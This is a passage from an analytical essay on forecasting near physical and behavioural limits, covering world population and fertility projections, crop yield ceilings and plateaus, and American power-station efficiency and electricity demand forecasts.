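The growth rate stopped rising within a decade of the theory's publication (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*), but the curve roughly matched the total population until the 1990s. In the late 1960s the population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than the curve, and it rose to about 10% above it. The curve's growth rate did not pass 2% until about 1977, and the curve did not catch up with the population until about 1993. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Anyone who checked only the total would have thought the theory sound for about 25 years after its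 central claim, that growth keeps accelerating, had failed.

A reader in 1960 could have used a definitional bound to work out that the curve must fail, and roughly when. A population's growth rate, leaving migration aside, is its birth rate minus its death rate. Even if nobody died, growth could not exceed the birth rate, which was then about 35 per 1,000 people, or 3.5% a year. Growth on the curve passes 3.5% in 1998. With a birth rate of 50 per 1,000, close to the highest national rates on record, the curve would still pass the limit in 2007.

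Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Their subtitle made the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and they called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold families to slightly more than two children. Rocha (2026) stresses this in their defence in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*. Cohen criticises them for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. Their paper supports this criticism, since the measures it mentions are legislation, heavier taxes on large families and space travel. China used compulsion, but in most countries family size fell without it.

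### Two drivers with different limits

Demographers already had a theory in which growth would slow. Frank Notestein gave an early version in 1945. The theory, now called the demographic transition, describes a shift from short lives and large families to long lives and small ones. Death rates fall first, mainly among infants and children, while birth rates stay high, so the population grows quickly. Birth rates then fall too, and growth slows until births and deaths roughly balance.

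Each driver's effect is easiest to see over one generation. About 49% of babies are girls. Multiplying births per woman by that share, and by the share of girls who survive to have children, gives the number of daughters who replace each mother. The table converts this number into yearly growth, assuming a generation lasts 28 years. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Births per woman | Girls who survive | Daughters replacing each mother | Long-run growth per year |
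|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the transition | 6 | 35% | 1.02 | 0.1% |
| Death rates have fallen | 6 | 80% | 2.34 | 3.0% |
| Every girl survives | 6 | 100% | 2.93 | 3.8% |
| Birth rates have fallen too | 2.1 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Birth rates keep falling | 1.4 | 99% | 0.68 | −1.4% |

When women have six children each, saving more of those children raises population growth from almost nothing to 3% a year. Once four girls in five survive, saving the rest can add only another 0.8 points, because the death rate cannot fall below zero. Unlike the bounds on clock speeds and the employed share, this one only stops the growth rate from rising further. The population keeps growing at the higher rate until women have fewer children.

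Births usually fall decades after child deaths do, because parents take time to notice that more of their children are surviving and customs change slowly. The length of this delay largely determines how large the population becomes. At 3% annual growth, a population multiplies by about 2.5 over a 30-year delay and by about 6 over a 60-year delay.

The table also shows where the replacement level of 2.1 comes from. Women need an average of 2.05 births to have one daughter, and slightly more to make up for girls who die young. If 6% of girls die before they can have children, replacement takes 2.18 births, so the level is a little higher for the whole world than for rich countries.

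A growing population keeps growing after fertility falls to replacement, because it has many more young people than old ones. Suppose a country has 100 million people under 28, 60 million aged 28 to 55, and 30 million aged 56 to 83. Suppose also that everyone dies at 84 and that, from today, each generation has just enough children to replace itself. After 28 years the three groups are 100, 100 and 60 million, and after 56 years all three are 100 million. The population has grown by 58%, from 190 to 300 million.

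Population momentum is the growth that continues after fertility falls because many young people are still reaching childbearing age. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes 79% of the expected growth in world population up to 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to momentum and 19% to longer lives. Births above replacement add almost nothing. The number of women aged 15 to 49 should rise from nearly 2.0 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s before falling.

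Notestein had the right theory, but in 1945 he forecast only 3.3 billion people for 2000, a little over half the actual number. He did not foresee how quickly vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides would cut death rates in poor countries after the war. Von Foerster's curve, which was based on the wrong theory, was 16% too high for the same year. For a forecast 40 or 50 years ahead, the starting growth rate mattered more than the theory of how growth would end.

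### Why the UN's totals were accurate

The UN has published world population projections since 1951. For each country, it starts with the number of men and women of each age and applies assumed rates of death, birth and migration year by year. It then adds up the country totals.

The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared UN projections of the population in 2000 with the UN's 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion. The 1958 projection was 6.28 billion, 3.6% too high after more than 40 years. The errors ranged from 1% for the 1996 projection to 7% for the 1968 projection, the only one off by more than 4%. Our World in Data's *The UN has made population projections for more than 50 years* (2023) found that the 1968 projection was almost exact for 1980 (4.46 billion against 4.44 billion), so its error emerged only in later decades.

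Much of the accuracy of population forecasts comes from how slowly populations change. The Council noted that most people alive today will still be alive in three or four decades, so a count of the present population already includes most of the future one. Some of the rest comes from errors that cancel each other.

| What the National Research Council measured | Typical error |
|---|---|
| World total for 2000 | 1% to 7% |
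| Countries, 5 years ahead | under 5% |
| Countries, 30 years ahead | 17% |
| Countries, in projections for 2000 made in 1972 | 18% |
| Children under 5 in Europe and Northern America, 15 years ahead | 12% too many |
| People aged 80 and over in Europe and Northern America, 15 years ahead | 12% too few |

The error exceeded 50% for some countries. Part of it came from wrong starting figures. In Nigeria, for example, the 1991 census cut population estimates by almost 30%. The estimate of the world's population in 1950 changed 17 times between 1951 and 1996. The Council found that forecast accuracy improved during the 1950s and 1960s, but little after that. Later forecasts of the population in 2000 were better mainly because they were made closer to the date.

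The errors by age were systematic. Forecasters expected too many births and too many deaths among old people, so they overestimated the number of children and underestimated the number of pensioners. These errors offset each other in the total, but they would have misled planners who used the figures to build schools or fund pensions.

All the UN projections for 2000 that the Council examined were too high. They share data and methods, so they are not independent tests, but errors that are all in the same direction suggest a faulty assumption. The Council attributed the errors mainly to fertility falling faster than expected in several countries. The effect on the total was small because one fewer birth in 1985 lowers the 2000 population by only one person and doesn't reduce the next generation's births until later. An accurate population projection over 20 or 30 years is therefore weak evidence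 that its fertility assumptions are right.

### A floor at replacement

Demographic transition theory explains why births fall, but not why they should stop falling at 2.1 per woman. Couples do not choose a family size to keep the world's population constant, and the only hard lower bound on births per woman is zero. The UN nevertheless assumed for a long time that fertility would settle at 2.1, because a population whose fertility stays far from replacement must eventually grow without limit or die out, and balance seemed the natural end of the process.

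The UN lowered the assumed level in stages, and once raised it again.

| UN projection | Where fertility in low-fertility countries was heading |
|---|---|
| Until the late 1990s | About 2.1 |
| 2002 revision | 1.85 |
| 2010 revision | Back towards 2.1 over the very long run |
| 2012 revision | A different level for each country |
| 2024 revision | An average of 1.4 by 2100, in countries whose population has already peaked |

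Some evidence supported the 2010 revision. During the 2000s fertility rose in most of the European countries where it had dropped below 1.3. Part of the earlier drop had also occurred because women were having children later. While births are being delayed, the yearly rate understates how many children women have over their lives, and it recovers when the delay stops. If the average age at birth rises by 0.1 years every year, the yearly rate is 10% too low, so a lifetime average of 1.4 shows up as 1.26.

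This reasoning led to a large error for South Korea. The 2010 revision projected that fertility there would recover to about 1.4 children per woman in the first half of the 2010s and then keep rising. Instead, it fell to 0.92 in 2019, a third below 1.4. Delayed childbearing cannot account for most of the gap. For women to be averaging 1.4 children over their lifetimes when the annual rate was 0.92, the average age at birth would have had to rise by about four months every year, nearly twice as fast as it did. By 2024 the rate was below 0.75.

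The errors went in both directions. The UN Population Division lists Ethiopia, Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the countries where fertility fell more slowly than expected, and Kenya and Nigeria among those where it fell faster. China, where it also fell faster, had the largest effect on the world total.

### The newest projections and their critics

The UN's 2024 revision remains the latest. The Overpopulation Project, a campaign group, reports in *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026) that the UN has postponed the July 2026 revision until 2027, partly because of aid cuts.

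The UN's 2024 revision projects that world population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% about a decade earlier, when its projection for 2100 was 700 million higher. Such a large change in ten years suggests that the earlier uncertainty range was too narrow, because it allowed for variation around an assumed recovery in fertility but hardly for fertility not recovering.

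The UN still assumes fertility will rebound in countries where it is low, because it expects couples there to gain more opportunity to have the children they want. It does not expect a return to the replacement level of 2.1 births per woman. For the 24 countries whose populations have already peaked and that have fewer than 1.4 births per woman, it puts the probability of returning to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1%.

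*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) traces the rebound to the UN's statistical model, which estimates a long-run fertility level for each country partly from countries where fertility has already recovered. Forecasts for countries without a recovery therefore depend partly on a group selected for having recovered. The record of broken limits on life expectancy has the reverse bias, because it leaves out the limits that held.

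Other forecasters expect fewer births than the UN, which projects world fertility of about 1.8 births per woman in 2100. The Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic research institute in Vienna, projects about 1.7 and a population of 9.9 billion. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle bases its projection of 1.59 on forecasts of the conditions that drive fertility. Critics object that those conditions are uncertain, and have faulted the data behind the institute's earlier projections.

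In *Terra Incognita*, the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) examined fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found that 219 had their own downward trends and that none was levelling off. The recent falls have been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, where earlier forecasters expected births to stay high the longest. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that smartphones or housing costs explain the pattern, and conjecture that modern life in general makes it expensive to have a third child and easy to have none. They argue that "nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1". They expect a small rebound as the effect of women having children later wears off, with East Asia staying near 1 birth per woman, Latin America around 1.2 and Northern Europe perhaps near 1.5.

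*Global fertility may fall below replacement for the first time in 2026* (Red Star News, 2026) reports a model projection that world population will peak at 9.0 billion in 2056, 0.8 billion above its 2024 level. If fertility stayed at replacement, population momentum and longer lives would add about 1.7 billion. Below-replacement fertility would therefore have to offset about half of that growth within 32 years. This is possible, but only if fertility keeps falling in the countries that now have the most births, which also have the poorest data.

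The present fertility level is also uncertain. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three estimates for the world: 2.2 from the Population Reference Bureau, 2.25 from the UN and 2.29 from the US Census Bureau. Replacement level is about 2.2 worldwide, so the lowest estimate could mean that fertility has already fallen below it, while the other two would put that a few years away. The paper also calculates that if fertility stayed indefinitely at the level the UN projects for 2100, the human population would eventually reach zero. At 1.8 births per woman, a population shrinks by about 0.5% a year and would take more than 400 years to fall by 90%. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that people will never respond to the decline, so as a forecast it deserves about as much weight as the one for November 2026.

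### Assumption drag

The political scientist William Ascher coined the term "assumption drag" in the 1970s, in a study of how well official forecasts had performed. He found that the forecasts suffered more from outdated core assumptions, which a more elaborate model cannot correct, than from the choice of method.

Fertility forecasts are especially prone to this because the usual warnings come late. Total population stays close to the projection for decades, as it did after 1968, so users have no reason to complain. Each new fall in births can also be mistaken for a delay in childbearing, which does explain part of it. A forecaster who drops the assumption has to choose another fertility level without a theory to determine which.

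Forecasters are sometimes right to be cautious about new data. Extending every fall in the birth rate would have produced wrong forecasts for Europe in the 2000s, as would extending the baby boom in the United States. Repeated errors in the same direction are the useful sign that an assumption is wrong. If a projection has fertility turning upward within five years, and the next revision forecasts the same upturn from a lower level, the assumed recovery has failed to appear. The latest observed rate, held constant, is then a better central forecast than a recovery, with a wide range on both sides.

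### Answers for growth, fertility and total population

World population cannot grow faster than its birth rate, so the bound on the growth rate was easy to find. Nobody seems to have used it to date the end of the acceleration, although the calculation needs only the birth rate. The UN's projections included the demographic transition, so they slowed while the 1960 curve from von Foerster and colleagues sped up. That curve was wrong by about 60 years on when growth would stop accelerating. No new source of growth replaced falling child deaths, and by 2000 the growth rate on the curve was nearly three times the actual one.

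Fertility has no known lower bound except zero. Widely used forecasts assumed a higher floor, and fertility fell below it. The errors were largest in countries where births were already low, reaching up to a third within a decade in South Korea. Fertility is now below 2.1 births per woman in more than half of all countries. Immigration can make up for missing births in a single country, and the UN expects it to be the main source of population growth in 52 countries and areas up to 2054, but it cannot add to the population of the world as a whole.

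World population has no known ceiling, and the ceilings that Pearl and others fitted to it failed. Forecasters were right to use births and deaths instead, and the UN's forecasts for 2000 were within a few percent. Forecasters were much less sure when the population would peak. In 2019 the UN still expected growth to continue beyond 2100, but three years later it expected a peak in the mid-2080s, although its estimate of the current population had hardly changed. Population momentum and longer lives replaced high fertility as the sources of growth, and both were visible in the age tables from the start. They have kept the population rising for some 60 years since the growth rate peaked, and will do so for another 30 to 60 if either current forecast is right.

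## Crop yields and the yield ceiling

Baffes and Etienne (2024), in *Yield Growth Patterns of Food Commodities*, attribute 70% of the growth in world crop production since the early 1960s to higher yields, meaning larger harvests per hectare, and the rest to extra cropland. Crops get their energy from sunlight, which puts a physical limit on yields. Forecasters disagree about how close farms are to that limit and whether it has already begun to slow yield growth.

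### Yield potential and the yield gap

Yield potential is the yield a crop variety would give if it had all the water and nutrients it could use and no weeds, pests or diseases, so that only sunlight, temperature and carbon dioxide limited its growth. For rainfed crops, the amount and timing of rain also limit the potential. The yield gap is the difference between the potential and what farmers harvest.

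Silva, Rijk and colleagues (2026), in *Agronomic management drives the wheat yield plateau in high-yielding environments*, calculated the gap between potential and actual yield for 141 wheat harvests in Flevoland, a very productive part of the Netherlands. They used a crop model to estimate a potential yield of 11.4 tonnes per hectare. Farmers harvested 8.5 tonnes, or 75% of that. Lack of water explained 0.1 tonnes of the gap and lack of nitrogen 0.5. The other 2.3 tonnes had other causes, probably including late sowing, compacted soil and disease.

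Average farm yields tend to level off near 80% of potential. Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022), in *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*, give this as the typical result for a competent grower with unlimited irrigation and the best available seed and methods. Beyond that point, more grain usually costs more than it earns. If a treatment costs $60 a hectare and wheat sells for $200 a tonne, it pays only if it adds more than 0.3 tonnes a hectare. A field at half its potential can often gain that much, but a field at 85% rarely can. Farmers also have to choose sowing dates and fertilizer before they know the season's weather.

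The 80% level is therefore a soft limit that can vary with prices. In three irrigated maize regions of Nebraska, farmers averaged 13.2 tonnes per hectare out of a possible 15.7, or 84%.

### What sets the ceiling

Yield potential is the product of three factors: the light the leaves intercept, the biomass (plant matter) the crop makes from each unit of light, and the share of that biomass that ends up as grain, called the harvest index. In a good wheat crop, the leaves might intercept about 7.5 million megajoules of usable light per hectare over a season and make about 2.7 grams of dry biomass from each megajoule, or about 20 tonnes. If half of that is grain, the harvest is 10 tonnes of dry grain, or nearly 12 tonnes at the moisture content of grain when farmers sell it. This is close to the potential in Flevoland.

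Each factor has its own limit. A crop cannot intercept more light than falls on the field, and modern crops already cover the ground for much of the season, though better timing can still help. In the model that Silva and colleagues used, warmer springs moved the flowering of Dutch wheat from about 21 June in the 1970s to about 1 June after 2010, so the grain now fills during the brightest weeks of the year.

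The harvest index, the share of a plant's biomass that goes into grain, cannot exceed 100%, and its practical limit is much lower because a plant needs stems and leaves. Traditional tall wheats put about a third of their biomass into grain, and the short varieties that spread from the 1960s put in about half. If the practical limit is slightly above 60%, as plant scientists have estimated, raising the harvest index further can add only about 24% to yields.

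Breeders now try to improve the remaining factor, the conversion of light into biomass. *Genetic Yield Gains In CIMMYT’s International Elite Spring Wheat Yield Trials* lists this among the main ways to raise yield potential. CIMMYT is an international maize and wheat breeding centre. *Enhanced radiation use efficiency and grain filling rate as the main drivers*, a later analysis of its trials, attributes most of the recent gains to better conversion and faster grain filling.

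The yield ceiling also changes with the climate. In the Dutch simulations, wheat yield potential rose by about 30 kilograms per hectare for each extra part per million of carbon dioxide. The sunlight on a field sets a hard bound on yield, but the yield potential agronomists calculate from it applies to one variety in one climate.

### Straight lines and compound growth

Many economic models project crop yields by assuming they grow at a fixed compound rate each year. Grassini, Eskridge and Cassman (2013), in *Distinguishing between yield advances and yield plateaus in historical crop production trends*, tested this assumption on 36 combinations of a crop (rice, wheat or maize) and a country or region. Their data ran from 1965 to 2010 and covered 84% of the world's rice production, 56% of its wheat and 71% of its maize.

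For each case they compared six curves:

- a straight line
- a straight line that changes slope once
- a rise that ends in a plateau
- a plateau that ends in a rise
- a curve that flattens smoothly into a plateau
- compound growth

The best curve for each case was the one with the smallest errors and no pattern in the errors over time. Straight lines, with or without a bend or a plateau, described every case adequately. Compound growth curves left a systematic pattern of errors in 75% of cases, and yields did not grow at a constant percentage rate throughout in any case.

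Compound growth fitted about as well as the best straight line in eight cases, including all three groups of American maize fields. It fitted American maize very slightly better, but Grassini and colleagues still preferred the straight line, partly because yield growth had slowed in other intensive farming systems.

The choice matters most in long forecasts. One published projection had California's irrigated rice yields growing by 1.4% a year from 2010 to 2050, which would raise them from about 9 tonnes per hectare to about 15 (a factor of 1.014⁴⁰ ≈ 1.74). But the state's average yield had not risen since 1990.

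When yields rise by the same amount each year, their percentage growth rate falls, so a falling rate is not by itself evidence of a ceiling. Rice yields in India rose by a steady 45 kilograms per hectare a year, which was 2.9% of the yield in 1970 (about 1,500 kilograms) but only 1.3% in 2010 (about 3,300 kilograms). A logistic curve that matches those growth rates at those yields levels off at about 4,800 kilograms, although nothing in the data suggests a limit there.

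Forecasts of American maize yields can be tested on later data. Some projections had yields growing by 2.8% a year, and a widely publicised goal of 20 tonnes per hectare by 2030 required 3.6%. The US Department of Agriculture's *Agricultural Statistics Board Briefing* (2026) gives the national yield for every year from 1996 to 2025. The table extends the 1996–2011 yields to 2025 in four ways. The 2.8% and 3.6% growth rates are applied from the straight line's value for 2011.

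| Method | Yield in 2025 (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|
| Straight line fitted to 1996–2011 | 11.7 |
| Compound curve fitted to 1996–2011 (1.4% a year) | 12.2 |
| Compound growth of 2.8% a year | 14.6 |
| Compound growth of 3.6% a year | 16.3 |
| Actual | 11.7 |

The exact match was partly luck, because 2025 was a good year. USDA's *Crop Production 2025 Summary* (2026) lists that year's yield of 186.5 bushels an acre as a record. Over 2015–2025, actual yields averaged 0.6% below the straight line and 3% below the fitted compound curve. The large errors came from assuming a growth rate far above the historical one. The choice between the line and the curve matters more later, because by 2050 the fitted line reaches 14.8 tonnes and the compound curve 17.3.

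### Detecting a plateau

Grassini and colleagues found upper plateaus, where yields stopped rising after a period of growth, in 14 of the 36 cases. These included rice in China, South Korea and California, and wheat in India and northwest Europe. Together the plateaus covered 33% of the world's rice production and 27% of its wheat. By 2010, yields had not resumed their earlier rise in any of the 14 cases.

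One analysis tested how soon a forecaster could have detected each plateau by deleting the data after it began, then restoring them one year at a time until the plateau became statistically significant. This took 4 to 18 flat years, depending on how much yields varied. About 8 were enough for irrigated rice or for wheat in northwest Europe, while wheat in the dry southern Great Plains of the United States needed many more. Detection also depends on how much of the earlier rise the data cover. A Dutch study that began its series in 1979 concluded that wheat yields were still rising, but a series starting in 1965 showed a plateau from 1993.

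A decade of data is not enough to tell whether growth in American maize yields has slowed. The national yield rose by 118 kilograms per hectare a year over 1996–2025. A line fitted to 2015–2025 rises by only 65 kilograms a year, and one fitted to 2014–2024 by 39, so replacing 2014 with 2025 raised the estimate by two thirds. Yields typically differ from the long-run line by more than half a tonne, which gives a slope measured over 11 years a standard error of about 54 kilograms. The slope of 65 is therefore about one standard error from both the long-run trend and zero.

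Kovak, in *Are U.S. Crop Yields Declining?*, reaches a similar conclusion from a longer history. Yields rose by only 27 kilograms per hectare a year from 1978 to 1988 and by 178 from 2000 to 2010, around a long-run average of 117. Kovak blames the recent weak years on excess rain in 2019, windstorms in 2020 and drought in 2022. He puts growth since 2015 at 16 kilograms a year and the 2025 yield at just under 6 tonnes per hectare. The long-run rate fits the USDA series, but these last two figures do not. DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026) reports a November forecast of 11.3 tonnes per hectare for the 2026 crop, about 3% below the 30-year line.

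An earlier warning concerned irrigated maize in the western Corn Belt, where farms were already near 80% of potential yield and yields showed no significant rise between 2002 and 2011. But Rizzo and colleagues, using farmers' reports from about 3,000 Nebraska fields a year, found that yields rose by 186 kilograms per hectare a year from 2005 to 2018. Favourable weather accounted for 48% of that rise, because cooler temperatures gave the grain longer to fill. Better management, mainly more nitrogen and denser planting, accounted for 39%, and better varieties for 13%. If the weather trend ends, yield growth could fall by nearly half even if management and varieties keep improving at the same rate.

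### Plateaus below the ceiling

Grassini and colleagues suggested that many plateaus appeared because farms were approaching yield potential. They also pointed to one-time gains from short varieties, fertilizer and irrigation, which raised yields as more farmers adopted them, but adoption cannot pass 100% of farms. A plateau does not prove that farms have reached the ceiling. One of the 14 plateaus was for maize in East Africa, where yields are far below potential and many farmers cannot get fertilizer or credit.

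Wheat yields in northwest Europe rose by 120 kilograms per hectare a year from 1961 to the mid-1990s and have since stayed at about 7.4 tonnes. Silva and colleagues tested whether yields had stalled because they had reached the ceiling. In official Dutch trials, new varieties raised potential yields by 74 to 84 kilograms a year between 1994 and 2016, and the changing climate added another 26 to 60, according to a crop model. Farm yields rose by 9 to 55 kilograms a year, depending on the region, so they fell further below the ceiling.

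Silva and colleagues therefore blame management. Dutch farmers grow wheat mainly between more valuable crops such as potatoes, so they often sow it late, on compacted soil, and give it less attention at busy times. Environmental rules also restrict what they can apply. These limits are soft, unlike the yield ceiling. The ceiling may still help explain why growth stopped in the 1990s, when potential was lower and farms were closer to it, but it does not explain why yields have stayed flat.

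The weak point in this argument is the estimate of breeding gains, because Silva and colleagues calculated the management effect as whatever remained after subtracting those gains. *Study: Reported crop yield gains from breeding may be overstated* (Moser, 2026) describes research on 849 wheat varieties at 17 sites in Argentina, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Breeders usually measure progress by growing old and new varieties side by side. New varieties yielded about 73 kilograms per hectare more for each year of progress, but only about half of that came from higher yield potential. The other half came from maintenance breeding, which keeps varieties adapted as diseases and the climate change. An old variety yields less today than it did when it was new, so the side-by-side comparison overstates how fast the ceiling has risen.

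The Dutch trials controlled diseases and allowed for differences between years, which should reduce this bias. Even if half of their measured gain was also maintenance, breeding and climate together would still have raised potential yield by roughly 65 to 100 kilograms a year, and the shortfall due to management would be about 25 to 75 kilograms a year instead of 67 to 114. The explanation would still hold, with a smaller effect. It may not hold for much longer, since Silva and colleagues mention a recent report from Germany of a possible ceiling in potential yield itself.

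Evidence from many regions suggests that the size of the yield gap helps to predict plateaus. Gerber, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Global spatially explicit yield gap time trends reveal regions at risk*, tracked ten crops from 1975 to 2010. For every crop except oil palm, where the gap had closed significantly between 1986 and 2000, yields were 1.8 to 3.8 times as likely to stagnate in the next 12 years. How fast the gap closed predicted stagnation more reliably than past yields did. This favours forecasts that use the distance to a bound over those that use only the trend.

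One study classed 84% of the world's rice area and 56% of its wheat area as under "ceiling pressure", meaning that the gap between farm yields and the best yields was closing or the best yields had stopped rising. For maize the figure was 25%, and both farm yields and the best yields were still growing on 60% of the area. However, the study's ceiling is the yield that the best growers achieve in similar conditions, which is usually 15–25% below yield potential. If the best growers in a region cut back on fertilizer, this ceiling stops rising even though the plants could still produce more.

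### Steady growth in the world total

Baffes and Etienne asked whether these regional slowdowns had slowed global yield growth. They converted the harvests of 144 crops, grown on 98% of the world's farmland, into calories and divided by the area planted. They found that the world yield rose by 109 "KCal" per hectare a year from 1961 to 2021, with no significant slowdown or acceleration.

Baffes and Etienne define 1 KCal as 1,000 kcal, so the yearly gain of 109 KCal is 109,000 kcal, the energy in about 33 kilograms of wheat. *Yield growth patterns of food commodities*, a World Bank summary for general readers, gives "109 KCal" without the definition. Anyone who read that as ordinary kilocalories would get about 33 grams of wheat.

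Their result is consistent with studies that found slower percentage growth. A gain of 109,000 kcal was 2.5% of the world yield in 1961 but 1.0% in 2021. The difference is clearest in maize, where growth fell from 2.6% a year in the 1960s to 1.7% in the 2010s while the yearly gain in calories rose by more than half. The straight line describes the past better, but demand for food usually grows in percentage terms. Baffes and Etienne cite an expected rise in demand of one third over the next three decades. Continuing the line for 30 years would raise yields by 30%, so yields alone would fall slightly short.

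World yield is an average weighted by area, so it can grow steadily while yields in some regions plateau. The plateaus that Grassini and colleagues found probably cover less than 8% of the world's cropland, since they account for about a third of rice and a quarter of wheat, and those two crops occupy 27% of the land. If yields on the plateaued land had been rising by 120 kilograms of grain per hectare each year, the plateaus would have cut the yearly gain in world yield by up to 32,000 kcal per hectare, or nearly a third. A fall that large would have been obvious in the data, so something offset it.

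The regional estimates in the journal version, *Yield growth patterns of food commodities*, show where the offset came from. The table gives the yearly yield gain before and after 1993, in thousands of kcal per hectare.

| Region | Before 1993 | After 1993 | Yield in 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 87 | 197 | 12,500 |
| Eastern Europe and Central Asia | 55 | 118 | 10,100 |
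| South and East Asia, and Oceania | 131 | 131 | 11,300 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 62 | 69 | 6,700 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 31 | 40 | 5,100 |
| Advanced economies | 165 | 188 | 17,800 |
| World | 107 | 111 | 10,900 |

Yield growth more than doubled in Latin America as farmers took up soybeans, and in Eastern Europe and Central Asia after central planning collapsed. Asia kept its pace even though rice yields in China and South Korea had levelled off, and gains in American maize helped to hide the plateau in European wheat. The study's text reports a gain of only 76 for the advanced economies, but its estimates give 176 for the whole period, which matches the yield levels.

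A steady world average can therefore hide limits as long as some regions still have room to raise yields. At its recent pace, Latin America would reach the advanced economies' present yield in about 27 years. The comparison is rough, because climates and crops differ, but it suggests the largest source of acceleration could weaken by mid-century. Sub-Saharan Africa has by far the most room, but at its present pace it would need about 300 years to reach that yield. Forecasters who extend the world trend assume that new regions will keep making gains as gains elsewhere stop.

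### Answers for crop yields

Agronomists could calculate the yield ceiling for a given place and variety, but their warnings poorly predicted when yields would level off. In 1999 the agronomist Kenneth Cassman reported that the genetic yield potential of rice and maize had stopped rising. California's rice yields had already been flat for nine years by then, and American maize yields have kept rising since. The calculated ceiling also shifted with varieties and climate, and farm yields in northwest Europe levelled off well below it.

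Many economic projections of food supply put no ceiling on yields, though some later ones let the growth rate decline. The California rice projection is an example of assumption drag, since it assumed yields would grow from 2010 even though they had been flat for 20 years.

If California's yields stay flat, that projection will be more than 70% too high by 2050. For American maize, forecasts that assumed growth of 2.8% and 3.6% a year gave yields for 2025 that were 25% and 39% too high. Those growth rates had never matched the trend, so the forecasts were wrong even without a break. Those who suspected a plateau in irrigated maize around 2011 made the opposite error. The date of a break is hard to establish even afterwards, and a forecaster who waits for statistical proof will usually be at least seven or eight years late.

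Faster gains in other regions, a shift towards high-yielding crops such as maize, and more farmland replaced the lost growth. The area under crops was roughly constant in the 1980s and 1990s, but grew by nearly 10 million hectares a year from 2002 to 2011. Forecasters could have foreseen these substitutes, because the same statistics that showed the plateaus also showed low yields in Latin America and Eastern Europe. These substitutes kept world food production growing, but could not restore yield growth for rice in California or wheat in northwest Europe.

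## Energy use, energy intensity and power-station efficiency

Physics limits how much of a fuel's energy a power station can turn into electricity. For most of the twentieth century, American power stations needed a little less fuel each year to generate the same amount of electricity, but that improvement ended in the 1960s. Electricity stopped getting cheaper soon afterwards, and demand, which had been doubling about every ten years, grew much more slowly. Forecasters took another decade to adjust to the slowdown.

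Energy intensity is the amount of energy an economy uses per unit of GDP. In 1975 the United States used 71.1 quads (a quad is 10¹⁵ British thermal units, or 1.055 exajoules) to produce output worth $1,499 billion, according to Allen, Cooper and colleagues (1976), in *U.S. Energy and Economic Growth, 1975-2010*. That comes to about 50 megajoules per dollar. It follows from the definition that

energy use = GDP × energy intensity

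so, as in growth accounting, the growth rates of the two factors add up. From 1976 to 2000 American GDP grew by 3.2% a year and energy use by 1.2%, so intensity fell by about 1.9% a year. The identity cannot fail, but a forecaster still has to predict both factors.

### The limit on steam plants

A steam power station burns fuel to boil water, drives a turbine with the steam, and condenses the steam with cooling water. No engine that turns heat into work can have an efficiency above

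η = 1 − T_cold / T_hot

where both temperatures are absolute. With steam at 538°C (811 kelvin) and cooling water at 30°C (303 kelvin), the limit is 1 − 303/811 = 63%. The best steam stations of the 1960s reached about 40%, because the water takes in much of its heat well below the peak temperature, and because boilers and turbines have losses of their own.

Engineers have little control over river temperature, so they raised the temperature of the steam. Ordinary steels slowly stretch and corrode above about 565°C. Around 1960 a Philadelphia utility opened the Eddystone station, which used costly alloys and was designed for steam at 649°C. Problems with the metal forced its operators to run it cooler. Even at 649°C, the formula limits efficiency to 67%, which would save at most 7% of the fuel. Coal was also cheap, so most utilities went back to about 540°C. The formula therefore sets a hard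 bound on efficiency at a given steam temperature, but the steam temperature itself has a soft limit that depends on the price of alloys and fuel.

Gordon (1992), in *Forward into the Past*, studied almost all American fossil-fuelled power stations from 1948 to 1987 and found that fuel efficiency and output per worker both rose quickly until the late 1960s. Average efficiency rose from about 24% in 1950 to about 33% in 1965. Lightfoot and Green (2001), in *Energy intensity decline implications for stabilization of atmospheric CO2 content*, report that average efficiency was still 32.5% in 1999.

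Between 1950 and 1965, average power-station efficiency rose by about 2 log points a year. Starting from 1950, the formula for the years until a bound gives ln(63/24.3) / 0.0196 = 49 years to reach the heat-engine limit, or 1999. With the 40% efficiency of the best working stations as the bound, it gives 25 years, or 1975. Efficiency levelled off about ten years before the earlier date. Once the best new stations stop improving, the average can rise only as utilities replace old stations, and that gain shrinks as fewer old ones remain.

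The historian Richard Hirsh argues in *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989) that this stagnation began before the troubles of the 1970s and left utilities unable to absorb them. Most managers did not recognise the stagnation, or did not want to, and concentrated on finance and public relations.

### The NERC fan

Allen and colleagues found that American energy prices fell relative to other prices from 1947 to 1970 and then began to rise. The average price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity was 1.8 cents in 1960, 1.7 cents in 1970 and 4.7 cents in 1980. Adjusted for inflation, it fell by more than a quarter in the 1960s and rose by nearly a third in the 1970s.

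Utilities had planned for growth of about 7% a year. From 1974, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), set up by the utilities to coordinate their networks, published a joint ten-year forecast every year. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, note that these forecasts proved too high and that NERC lowered the forecast growth rate each year. Plotted together, the forecasts look like a fan, because each line starts a year later and rises less steeply than the one before. The table compares forecasts reproduced by NREL, the US government's renewable energy laboratory, with the growth in electricity sales over the following ten years.

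| Year of forecast | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% | 2.3% |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 2.6% |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1986 | 2.2% | 2.7% |
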